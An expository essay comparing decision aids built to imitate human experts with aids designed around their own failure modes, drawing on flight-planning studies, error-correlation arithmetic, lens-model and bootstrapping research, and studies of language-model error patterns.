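# Should automated decision systems imitate human experts or be designed around their own failure modes?

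## The two design answers and what they mean

A decision aid is a system that gives people a forecast, a warning or a recommended action but leaves the decision to them. Examples include storm warnings, route planners for pilots and programs that help military staff think through an enemy's options. All of these are sometimes wrong, and designers can respond in two broad ways. The first, expert imitation, is to build the aid to reproduce skilled people's reasoning, choices or pattern of mistakes, so that its advice and errors look familiar. The second is to build the best machine available, expect it to make its own kinds of errors, and design the way people use it around those errors.

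Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave airline pilots a program that proposes a new route when weather blocks the planned one. In one of their scenarios an aircraft has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, on a summer day. Thunderstorms lie scattered over the route, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft cannot climb above 33,000. The program searches for the shortest route on which the forecast shows no rain and no turbulence, and it returns one to the east that runs between two large, severe storm cells. By the forecast, that route is clear. But summer storms in Texas change fast, and the two cells could grow together with the aircraft between them. The program had no means of allowing for this because, in the paper's words, it "treated forecasts as reality". Most pilots do allow for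 it: of the ten who had to draw a route themselves, with no suggestion on the screen, nine chose a different one. (The tenth drew the bad route unaided, so this is not a mistake that only a machine makes.)

One repair is to make the program reason more like a pilot and work out what happens if a storm drifts further than predicted. The other is to keep the route search, which finds fuel-saving routes that pilots miss, and change the system around it. For example, Layton and colleagues suggest showing an alert when a proposed route runs too close to a developing storm, or keeping that route off the screen. The two repairs overlap somewhat, because a program that withholds routes close to storms behaves more like a cautious pilot even though it doesn't reason like one.

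A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that trigger it. The flight planner, for example, leaves no margin for a wrong forecast when the weather near the shortest route is changeable. A system is brittle if it performs well in the situations its designers foresaw and poorly just outside them. In *Weasel*, a paper on a military planning aid, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder trace brittle behaviour to factors that affect the right answer but that the system does not model. Every model leaves something out, so they expect every decision aid to be brittle somewhere, and they warn that in complex fields it is hard to predict where.

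Copying experts does not remove brittleness. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues expect any program for a complex real-world task to have gaps, whether it uses mathematical optimisation or "expert systems" techniques, which encode specialists' knowledge. A flight planner built from pilots' rules would still fail in situations nobody had thought to write a rule for.

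Automation bias, the corresponding weakness on the human side, is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available evidence. Examples are a pilot who accepts the eastern route without opening the storm map and one who takes an unlit warning light as proof that nothing is wrong. The term describes the behavior but doesn't explain it. Layton and colleagues call the related term "overreliance" a rather shallow label, because some of their pilots did draw and compare alternatives and still ended up with the program's poor route.

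### What an imitation can copy

For the flight planner, copying the reasoning would mean programming in the way pilots think about uncertain forecasts. Copying the choices would mean collecting the routes pilots pick and fitting a model to predict them, without a theory of why pilots choose them. Copying the pattern of mistakes would mean making the program err where pilots do, for instance by overlooking a headwind. A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

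Smith and colleagues describe an early attempt to copy human reasoning. In 1979 Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth studied people planning a day of errands on paper and built a planning program from the data. An earlier program, ABSTRIPS, had worked strictly from the top down, settling the most critical parts of a plan before filling in the details. People plan more loosely. Halfway through arranging one errand, they notice that they could do another on the way. The Hayes-Roth program therefore had many small specialist routines post partial decisions to a shared "blackboard" at several levels of detail at once, so a detail could change the broader plan. Smith and colleagues thought that the "non-human" order of work in ABSTRIPS might make its plans, and its explanations of them, less acceptable to users, but they report no test of this. They add that the errands task was very simple and lacked the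 time limits that normally shape such plans, so the program could at best copy how people reason under easy conditions.

A model that imitates human experts can avoid some of their mistakes because it gives the same answer to the same inputs, whereas people sometimes decide similar cases differently. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) cites a finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that predictions of judges' decisions may do better than the judges because the predictions are less noisy. But if the judges all err in the same direction, a model of their decisions will too.

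Designers can also copy just the pattern of human mistakes. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) recorded which cases people got wrong and used this to build aids with human-like, random or deliberately un-human-like errors. A good overall score does not show which kind of aid a user has. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which covers ways to measure whether people and image-recognition systems make similar errors, argues that human-level accuracy does not imply human-like decision making. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) explains that two systems with the same average score can fail on different images. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), the machines' mistakes resembled those of other machines and differed from people's.

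"The same mistakes" can mean mistakes of the same kind or mistakes on the same cases, and one can occur without the other. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer they searched for a short program that would produce exactly that answer, and they found one for roughly half of the human errors and a slightly larger share of the machine errors. People and language models went wrong in similar ways, settling on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle the rule was to colour the odd shape out red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples and fails on the third.

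But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's and a model's success rates on each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A checker familiar with human mistakes would recognise many of the models' mistakes but would look for them on the wrong puzzles. The study covered two openly available models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. Its programs show which rule could have produced an answer, but not how the solver reached it.

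A designer can also imitate experts in some parts of a system and not in others. Hayes and colleagues built Weasel, a planning aid that helps intelligence analysts work out what an enemy force might do. Its displays reproduce the sketches that analysts make on paper and map overlays, to fit how they think about the task. But its search deliberately differs from theirs. Hayes and colleagues had watched experts overlook relevant options and hold on to assumptions after the situation changed, so they had the program systematically enumerate the enemy deployments consistent with a stated set of assumptions.

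### The choice as Schneier and Sanders put it

The case for human-like mistakes is that people have long practice in catching them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gives examples: casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff count instruments after surgery, and accountants enter every sum twice. The essay is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and proposes two lines of research. Engineers could make the models' mistakes more human-like, or build new ways of catching the mistakes the models actually make.

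For the human-like option, they suggest adapting reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. Trainers could use something similar to penalise mistakes more heavily the less intelligible they are. For the other option, they suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would not tolerate for long.

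They argue that human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge and in clusters. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted. Language models, on their account, err at seemingly random points across all subjects and give false answers as confidently as true ones. They concede that some model errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers to a poll. Models favour familiar names and lose track of the middle of long documents, perhaps much as people do. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules are tricks that people play on each other, but others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters, would fool no human.

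Later evidence supports the concession about wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 openly available models were inconsistent in similar ways when only the context or framing of a problem changed.

The evidence supports the claim about scatter less well. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, found that a given model on a given task tends to fail in a few repetitive ways, such as calling a function that does not exist. They had a larger model write simple filters for these patterns. In one programming task, the filters caught 69.4% of the bad outputs from the model they were written for but only 24.4% of those from other models, so a list of one model's failure modes may not apply to another. The study covers only small models and four narrow tasks, and for one model on one task the filters caught just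 4% of the errors. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found the reverse of the claimed contrast in school mathematics, where the models' errors were tightly clustered and the students' errors varied more. However, the models had been told to play a student, which may explain some of the similarity among their errors.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give Schneier and Sanders partial support. They typically put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give different ones:

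error = bias² + variance

The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from variance, and combining several attempts reduced that share. But this variance is randomness between repeated attempts at one question, while Schneier and Sanders were describing scatter across subjects. The difference matters for their proposed remedy because repeated questioning exposes variance but does nothing about bias. The flight planner's error is all bias, since it will return the route between the storms every time it is given the same forecast and limits.

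So "random" seems too strong a word for machine errors. They often have a structure, though often not one that a person would guess. That makes them easier to design around than truly random errors, since nobody can prepare for a specific error that might turn up anywhere.

### Anticipating an error and detecting it

Designers and managers who can anticipate where a machine will make errors can keep it away from those cases. The person at the screen can refuse a particular piece of advice if they detect an error in it. Schneier and Sanders's contrast covers both anticipation and detection. Experience of other people helps us anticipate where they will make mistakes, and a hesitant "I don't know" helps us detect an unreliable answer.

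Being able to foresee an error does not mean being able to notice it, or vice versa. Advice to put glue on pizza, one of the essay's examples, is hard to foresee and easy to notice. The error in the route between the storms was closer to the reverse. Layton and colleagues foresaw it and chose the scenario because of it, but the pilots had to notice it on a screen where the route satisfied every limit the program had checked. Two of the pilots whom the paper follows closely had the knowledge to reject that route but did not apply it in time. They chose the route, then said at the debriefing that the western one was better.

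Familiar errors should be easier to anticipate, but they may not be easier to detect, because a checker prone to the same slip may miss it. The value of a second opinion depends on how often both parties are wrong together. Mao and colleagues offer a hint, though in their study machines were checking people. Gemini 3 Pro, one of their language-model graders, differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 28.7% of real students' solutions, but on only 12.8% of solutions written by other language models. A second human grader, marking 50 of the students' solutions, never differed by that much. Familiarity seems to have helped there, but the graders had a reference answer, which a pilot choosing a route does not have.

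Several kinds of evidence bear on whether to imitate experts or design for difference, and each answers a different question. Theory can show what follows if person and machine err on the same cases or on different ones, but not how often each happens. Statistical models that copy experts show how accurate imitation can be, though they leave open whether anyone catches the remaining errors. Controlled experiments can isolate how a human-like aid affects its users, usually in short tasks with little at stake. Forecast verification, which compares forecasts with the weather that followed, provides long records of where models and forecasters go wrong. Accident reports describe in detail how a failure unfolded but rarely include how often the same equipment worked. Design and certification practice shows what engineers and regulators will accept, which is weaker evidence that the accepted designs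 work.

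## Theory: what shared and unshared errors do to a joint decision

Suppose a person and a decision aid answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 80 right. How well they can do together depends on which 20 each gets wrong.

If the person and the aid get the same 20 questions wrong, they always agree, so the person scores 80 with or without the aid, however much they trust it.

If the errors are independent, an error by the person makes an error by the aid neither more nor less likely. The aid then also gets a fifth of the person's 20 wrong questions wrong, so both are wrong on four. On 16 questions only the person is wrong, on another 16 only the aid is, and on the remaining 64 both are right. The person would score 96 by choosing the right answer in every disagreement and 64 by always choosing the wrong one.

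If the errors never coincide, each party is right on the 20 questions the other gets wrong, and both are right on the remaining 60. The best possible score is then 100 and the worst is 60.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 | 64 |
| Never coincide | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

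*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* starts from the same two limits. The best score counts every question that at least one party gets right, and the worst counts only those that both get right. The error overlap is the share of questions that both get wrong. If the two accuracies stay the same, removing one question from the overlap adds one to the best score and takes one off the worst. Less overlap therefore helps a person who picks well between two answers and hurts a person who picks badly.

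Full independence is rare, because a blurred photograph or an ambiguous symptom is hard for everybody. Researchers usually report an error correlation, which is 1 for identical errors and 0 for independent ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the conversion:

error overlap = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The pair in the example are both wrong on 4 + 16ρ questions in 100. At a correlation of 0.4 that is about 10 questions, and the best possible score drops from 96 to just under 90.

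*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that committees of three human raters got 62.5% of items right and a language model got 65.3%, with an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models. These figures imply a best possible joint score of about 77.5%, and the study reports 77 to 78%. But giving people the model's help changed their accuracy by only a few points and sometimes lowered it. Automatic rules for choosing between the two answers did little better overall than the better source alone.

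### What a person does with a disagreement

To get from the limits to an actual score, suppose the person settles on an answer, then sees the aid's, and keeps their own whenever the two agree. This is close to what people do. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, people abandoned an answer that the aid had just confirmed in about 1% of decisions or fewer. Under this assumption, only disagreements can change the score.

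Call the person's accuracy alone h. When the person is wrong and the aid is right, the person switches at some rate a, and each switch gains a right answer. When the person is right and the aid is wrong, the person switches at some rate b, and each switch loses one. So:

joint accuracy = h + a · P(person wrong, aid right) − b · P(person right, aid wrong)

If person and aid are equally accurate, the two probabilities are equal, because both parties make the same number of errors and the shared ones come off both totals. Writing d for that common probability:

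joint accuracy = h + d(a − b)

An aid whose errors differ from the person's has a larger d, but it helps only if a exceeds b, meaning that the person accepts opposing advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If the person accepts 60% of the right opposing advice and 30% of the wrong, the score stays at 80 with identical errors, rises to 84.8 with independent errors, and reaches 86 with errors that never coincide. If the two rates are swapped, the scores are 80, 75.2 and 74.

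If a and b are equal, the overlap drops out and the formula reduces to h + a(m − h), where m is the aid's accuracy, so the pair's accuracy falls between the person's and the aid's. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) includes a "coin flip" model of this kind, in which the person settles every disagreement at random. Someone who is right 80% of the time and has a 93%-accurate aid would score 86.5% that way, and would do better to always follow the aid.

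Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether images made of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two parties might pool their judgements. Participants' performance with the aid was closest to the two least efficient models and fell well short of the statistical ideal. The task was artificial, but the pattern is common. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

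### When a better aid makes a person worse

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, go further, and argue that a person can do worse with a good aid than with none. (The paper dates from the era of expert systems and went online in 2013.) Their aid is right 70% of the time and their user 60%. The user looks at the advice first, thinks about it, and accepts it half the time, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. After a rejection there is less time left to solve the problem, and the user's accuracy drops to 40%. The result is:

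0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

So the user would have done better to ignore the aid, and better still to accept everything it recommended.

This result depends largely on the lost time. If the user still got 60% right after a rejection, the pair would score 65%, which is better than the user alone but worse than the aid alone. The pair does worse than the user alone only when accuracy after a rejection falls below 50%. Such a drop is plausible for a pilot with a storm ahead, but less so for someone with an afternoon to decide.

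Lehner and colleagues expect readers to object that users accept good advice more often than bad. They reply that nobody should assume this without strong reasons, since it would mean that the weaker problem-solver can judge the stronger one's work before attempting the problem. Their reply seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A pilot who would never have found a fuel-saving route can still see on the map that it runs between two storms.

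The joint score improves when the user can tell right advice from wrong. If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the score rises from 55% to 66%, even with the lost time. If the user accepts 90% of right advice and only 10% of wrong advice, the score reaches 68% with an aid that is right 55% of the time. In this arithmetic, a less accurate aid can produce a higher joint score if its failures are easier for the user to recognise.

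In their last step, they suppose that the aid gets right everything the user would have got right, so the user also fails on every problem where the aid fails. The joint score is then 67%. They compare this with 68% and call the effect small, but the 68% comes from the example with the weaker aid and the more discerning user. With everything else equal, independent errors would give 74%, so the overlap lowers the joint score by about seven points. This strengthens their conclusion that the popular idea of designing aids to mimic human experts "may be misguided".

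### How much a good rule could extract

A person's poor choices might hide information that a better way of combining the answers could use. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this by having a statistical model combine the answers. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

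The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks, so adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was less accurate. This gain appeared only when the person and the network were fairly close in performance. A lower correlation would widen that range, but even a correlation of zero would not remove the limit. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that correlation is the key limit on what combining can achieve, and that good advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible. They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building machines that mimic human thinking.

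If one party is far better than the other, however, a higher correlation between their errors can raise joint accuracy, because the rule can use the weaker party's answers to estimate the error they share and correct for it. In the model, this happens when the weaker party's ability divided by the stronger's is less than the correlation. A formula can make this correction if it has the right numbers, but a person working at a screen probably could not.

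Confidence also mattered. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs scored 74.8% when the model used both parties' confidence and corrected for their habitual mix-ups between categories, and 63.6% when it did neither. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two conditions for complementarity, where the pair does better than either party alone: their errors must differ, and their confidence must track accuracy. Like a − b in the formula, confidence helps to show whom to believe when the two disagree. These results don't show what a user would gain from the same aid, because they concern what a rule can extract from two sets of answers, and because Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with other pairs.

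A rule also needs to know how good the aid is, and users often don't, because models change and people put them to new uses. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who knows only that the aid's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the two parties' errors are independent or tend to go in opposite directions, a cautious rule exists that is sure to improve on the forecaster's own predictions. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, such a rule exists only when

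γ < δ × v

where γ is the largest covariance the two errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance the aid's predictions might have with the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is error. Good forecasters have a small v, so for them even slightly shared errors can rule out a guarantee. (They might still gain from the aid, but they couldn't be sure of it in advance.)

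Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Prompting the models to think differently from people turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts. In that attempt, on the survey experiments, the models' mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The gain is tiny, but it shows that a less accurate model can improve a combined forecast more than a more accurate one.

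### Expecting errors and catching them

Safety engineers often care about a narrower quantity than joint accuracy, namely how many of the machine's errors get past the person. If the person catches some fraction of them, the rest go through:

undetected error = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If an aid is wrong in 2% of cases and its user catches 90% of its errors, it makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and 20 get through, or 0.2% of cases. If another aid is wrong in only 1% of cases but its user catches half of its errors, it makes 100 errors and 50 get through, or 0.5%. The first aid is wrong twice as often, but fewer than half as many of its errors get through. Its user also has to correct 180 errors instead of 50, which takes time that this formula does not include.

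The overlap limits the detection rate, because a person who checks the aid by working out the answer can catch an error only where their own answer is right. In the 80-out-of-100 example, the aid makes 20 errors. The person can catch none of them if they make the same errors, at most 16 if the errors are independent, and at most 20 if the errors never coincide. A person who gives way to wrong opposing advice 30% of the time would catch none, about 11 and 14 respectively.

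All this assumes that the person checks every case, but most aids are meant to make that unnecessary. Suppose there is time to check only 20 of the 100 answers. If the aid's errors never coincide with the person's and the person has no idea where they fall, someone checking 20 answers at random will catch about four of the aid's errors and miss about 16. If the aid's errors are identical to the person's own, the person may well sense which 20 questions are difficult and check exactly those, but will get all 20 wrong again.

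The central difficulty in choosing between the two designs is that errors like our own are easier to expect but harder to catch, while the reverse is true of errors unlike our own. In the formula for equal accuracies, an aid that errs differently from its user raises d but may lower a − b. If d doubles from 10 to 20 cases in 100 while a − b falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain stays at four points.

Users can work around the weaknesses of both designs. If a machine shares its user's errors, a user who expects an error but cannot correct it can still delay the decision or hand it to a colleague with different training. If the machine's errors differ from the user's, the user can learn where it fails. Lehner and colleagues cite an experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked could lead to a dramatic improvement in performance. They also suggest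 building warnings into the aid, for instance when important data are missing or a small change in the inputs would change the recommendation. If users can learn an aid's weak spots this way, the case for unlike errors becomes much stronger, because a list of weak spots does not give users the knowledge they lack to catch a shared error.

### When agreement means little

Agreement also affects the person's confidence, which the table at the start leaves out. Identical errors look harmless there because the person's best and worst scores are both 80. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an aid each flag 70% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones. After a single flag, the chance that the patient is sick is only 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick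 ones. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

The more closely an aid imitates the doctor, the less evidence its agreement provides. Suppose now that the aid always flags the same patients as the doctor. Its flag then adds no information, and the probability that a patient flagged by both has the disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the aid for an independent second opinion will believe the probability is 83% and may start treatment.

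Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They split the effect of an aid into the value of the new information it brings, minus the harm from the person's misuse of it. In their model, each party draws on a pool of clues, and what matters is the share of the aid's clues that the person already has. If that share is below half, even a weak aid helps a person who neglects the correlation. Above half, a weak aid does harm, and it starts to help only once its precision (a measure of how little its estimates scatter around the truth) exceeds

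(p₀ + p) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of clues in common, p is the precision of the person's own estimate, and p₀ is the precision of what was known beforehand. With p₀ and p both set to 1 and two-thirds of the clues in common, the aid needs about two-thirds of the person's precision before it is worth showing. When the share is above three-quarters, with the same settings, the person does best either alone or by leaving the decision to the aid. These are results about a model, and Amin and colleagues do not test them on data. Their advice to designers is to train aids to predict what people miss.

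The benefit of an aid depends on how far its errors overlap with those of its user, who may not be the expert the designers copied. A program that imitates a leading specialist will share many errors with that specialist and perhaps far fewer with a junior doctor. Amin and colleagues note that an aid which mostly summarises evidence an expert already uses adds little for the expert but may still help others. Imitating experts therefore seems more useful for bringing specialist skill to novices than for giving specialists a second opinion.

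### Where the assumptions fail

Real decisions often have more than two possible answers, so two parties can both be wrong and still disagree. Their disagreement at least warns the person that something is wrong. A pilot and a flight-planning system that propose different bad routes are safer than a pair that proposes the same bad route.

The formulas also treat every error as equally bad. When the person's and the aid's errors never coincide, a person who accepts 60% of the aid's opposing advice when it is right and 30% when it is wrong corrects 12 of their own errors and adopts six of the aid's. This reduces total harm if all errors are equally harmful, but increases it if each of the aid's errors is more than twice as harmful as each of the person's. A designer would therefore have to weight each kind of error by the harm it does, which is hard to estimate for rare disasters. Depending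 on those weights, a machine that makes odd but minor mistakes may be better or worse than one that makes fewer, familiar but serious mistakes.

The formulas treat h, a, b and the detection rate as fixed, which is the assumption most likely to fail because people change. Experiments comparing human-like aids with aids unlike humans have found that the rates at which people take advice change with the aid's pattern of errors. The person's own accuracy can change too. Someone who has watched an aid get 50 answers right in a row may stop working out their own, leaving no independent answer to compare with the aid's.

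For the same reason, the error rate and the detection rate may move together. Suppose that the two aids with error rates of 2% and 1% are an old and a new version of one product, and that users have relaxed with the new version, catching 50% of its errors instead of 90%. The rate of undetected errors then rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but the effect may be real. Amin and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that an update that makes an aid more accurate can make the person and aid perform worse together, because people rely on the aid too much.

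## Systems built as copies of expert judgement, and how they performed

The simplest way to copy an expert's choices is to fit an equation to them. Suppose a psychologist reads the test scores of several hundred patients and rates how likely each one is to be psychotic. A researcher lists the scores beside the ratings and uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

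predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

The equation then rates new patients in the psychologist's place. The fitting does not use the true diagnoses, so the equation can only reflect what this psychologist tends to conclude. Researchers call the scores "cues" and the method "bootstrapping".

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tried copying the judgement of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in complicated patterns among the scores, so a weighted sum seemed a poor substitute for their judgement.

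Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 means the ratings are useless and higher is better. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average copy 0.31. The copy was more accurate than its original for 25 of the 29 psychologists, and no psychologist scored more than about 0.01 above their own copy. Goldberg then fitted the copies to some of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. Even when fitted to a tenth of the patients, the copies were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

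The gain is real but small, and both results are poor. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 on the same patients, and a simple formula that adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44.

### Why a copy can beat its original

A copy of an expert's judgement can be more accurate than the expert because it is less noisy. An expert who rates the same profile on two days may give different ratings because of boredom, fatigue, illness or distraction. A copy that uses a weighted sum removes this random variation, but it also leaves out any useful knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. The copy is more accurate if the variation caused more error than the missing knowledge would have prevented.

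The lens model equation, which psychologists worked out in the 1960s, puts the two losses side by side. It treats both the judgement and the true outcome as weighted sums of the same cues, plus something left over:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows it.
- Rₛ is the consistency of the judge: how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judge's ratings.
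- G is the matching: how closely those two weighted sums agree with each other.
- C is the correlation between what is left over on each side. It is above zero if the judge knows something useful that the weighted sums miss.

The copy is perfectly consistent and has no residual, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

Suppose a judge has a matching of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.8, the outcome has a predictability of 0.7, and C is zero. The judge scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, and the copy scores 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. An equation fitted to the outcomes would score 0.70, or slightly less on new cases, since some of its fit is luck.

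Removing the inconsistency accounts for the rise from 0.50 to 0.63. Copying can't recover the remaining 0.07, because that loss comes from the judge's weights. If a psychologist gives one score too much weight, the copy will do the same for every patient. In the terms Hägele and colleagues use for language models, copying removes variance but keeps bias. Building the copy from several experts helps only if they make different mistakes, as Cronbach and Gleser warn in a passage Goldberg quotes.

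The same equation shows when a copy should be less accurate than the judge. In the example, this would happen if C were above about 0.29. Among Goldberg's psychologists, C averaged only 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the average psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, and knowledge outside the weighted sum raised it by about 0.05, so the copy was slightly more accurate.

Averaging experts' ratings is another way to remove inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, better than the typical copy. Fitting an equation to the averaged ratings lowered the score to 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the randomness, so the equation could only leave out some of what the psychologists knew. But few hospitals can have 29 psychologists rate every patient.

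These results are about replacing the judge, and they are much less encouraging for a decision aid. If C is zero, the judge's ratings differ from the copy's only by noise, so the judge gains nothing by departing from the copy, and complementarity cannot occur. The copy is also not much of a second opinion. In the worked example, its ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with the judge's. The equation fitted to outcomes is more accurate and more independent of the judge, with a correlation of 0.72.

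### The gain nearly disappears with real experts

One study of one questionnaire can't settle how often copies outperform the judges they imitate. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, collected the terms of the lens model equation for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version, which has the same title, covers 249 tasks.) The average judge scored 0.55 and the average copy 0.64. Matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79, not far from the values in the worked example.

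Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the copies' scores by multiplying G by Rₑ for each task. They did not test the equations on new cases, which they say is the only real test of a copy. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later meta-analysis that also corrected for measurement flaws in the original studies, again found copies more successful than people. The advantage was larger where the studies had an objective outcome to check against.

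The copies' average advantage was 0.11 in the tasks with novices but only 0.01 in the 27 tasks with experts. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, perhaps because their tasks were harder to predict, but their average C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. They seem to have used information that the weighted sums missed, either by combining cues in more complicated ways or by noticing things that the researchers had not recorded. This made up for nearly all the accuracy they lost through inconsistency.

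The copies' advantage also depended on the task. It was larger when the researcher gave the judges a list of cue values than when the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. It was also larger when the outcome was predictable and the judge was erratic. Many of the studies took place in laboratories, with two or three unrelated cues and a formula for the right answer. Those conditions favour an equation, whereas a pilot looking at a weather map must first decide what counts as a cue.

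Adding an expert's extra knowledge to a machine's forecast could still help, but the averages suggest a modest gain. If a formula could isolate the part of experts' judgement that the weighted sum misses, and add it with the ideal weight to an equation fitted to outcomes, the correlation would rise from 0.74, the average predictability for experts, to about 0.75. But C ranged from slightly below zero to 1 across the tasks, so in some of them the expert's extra knowledge must have been worth a lot more.

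### How much expertise the copy contains

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that when a model outperforms the expert it copies, this does not show that it has captured the expert's skill. Any equation is consistent, even one with arbitrary weights. To show that the expert's weights are worth having, a researcher must compare them with weights from another source.

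Dawes and Corrigan had made that comparison in 1974. For each of several tasks, they generated 10,000 equations with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table shows Dawes's reported correlations with the true outcomes.

| Task | Judges | Copies | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
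|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

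In every row, the copies beat the judges but lost to equal weights. They clearly beat random weights only in the artificial task with ellipses. On this evidence, the experts' weights added almost nothing, and in the admissions study they made the predictions worse.

That study, which Dawes first published in 1971, covered 111 psychology students admitted to the University of Oregon between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated how well they had turned out. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ratings. An equally weighted combination of a standard entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The 0.19 is uncertain because Dawes could calculate it for only 23 of the 111 students, as the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year.

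The weights matter so little because quite different weights give similar answers, as long as each cue is weighted in the right direction. For example, if X and Y are two uncorrelated cues with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. So an expert who knows which cues to use, and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, has supplied most of the information needed to build the equation.

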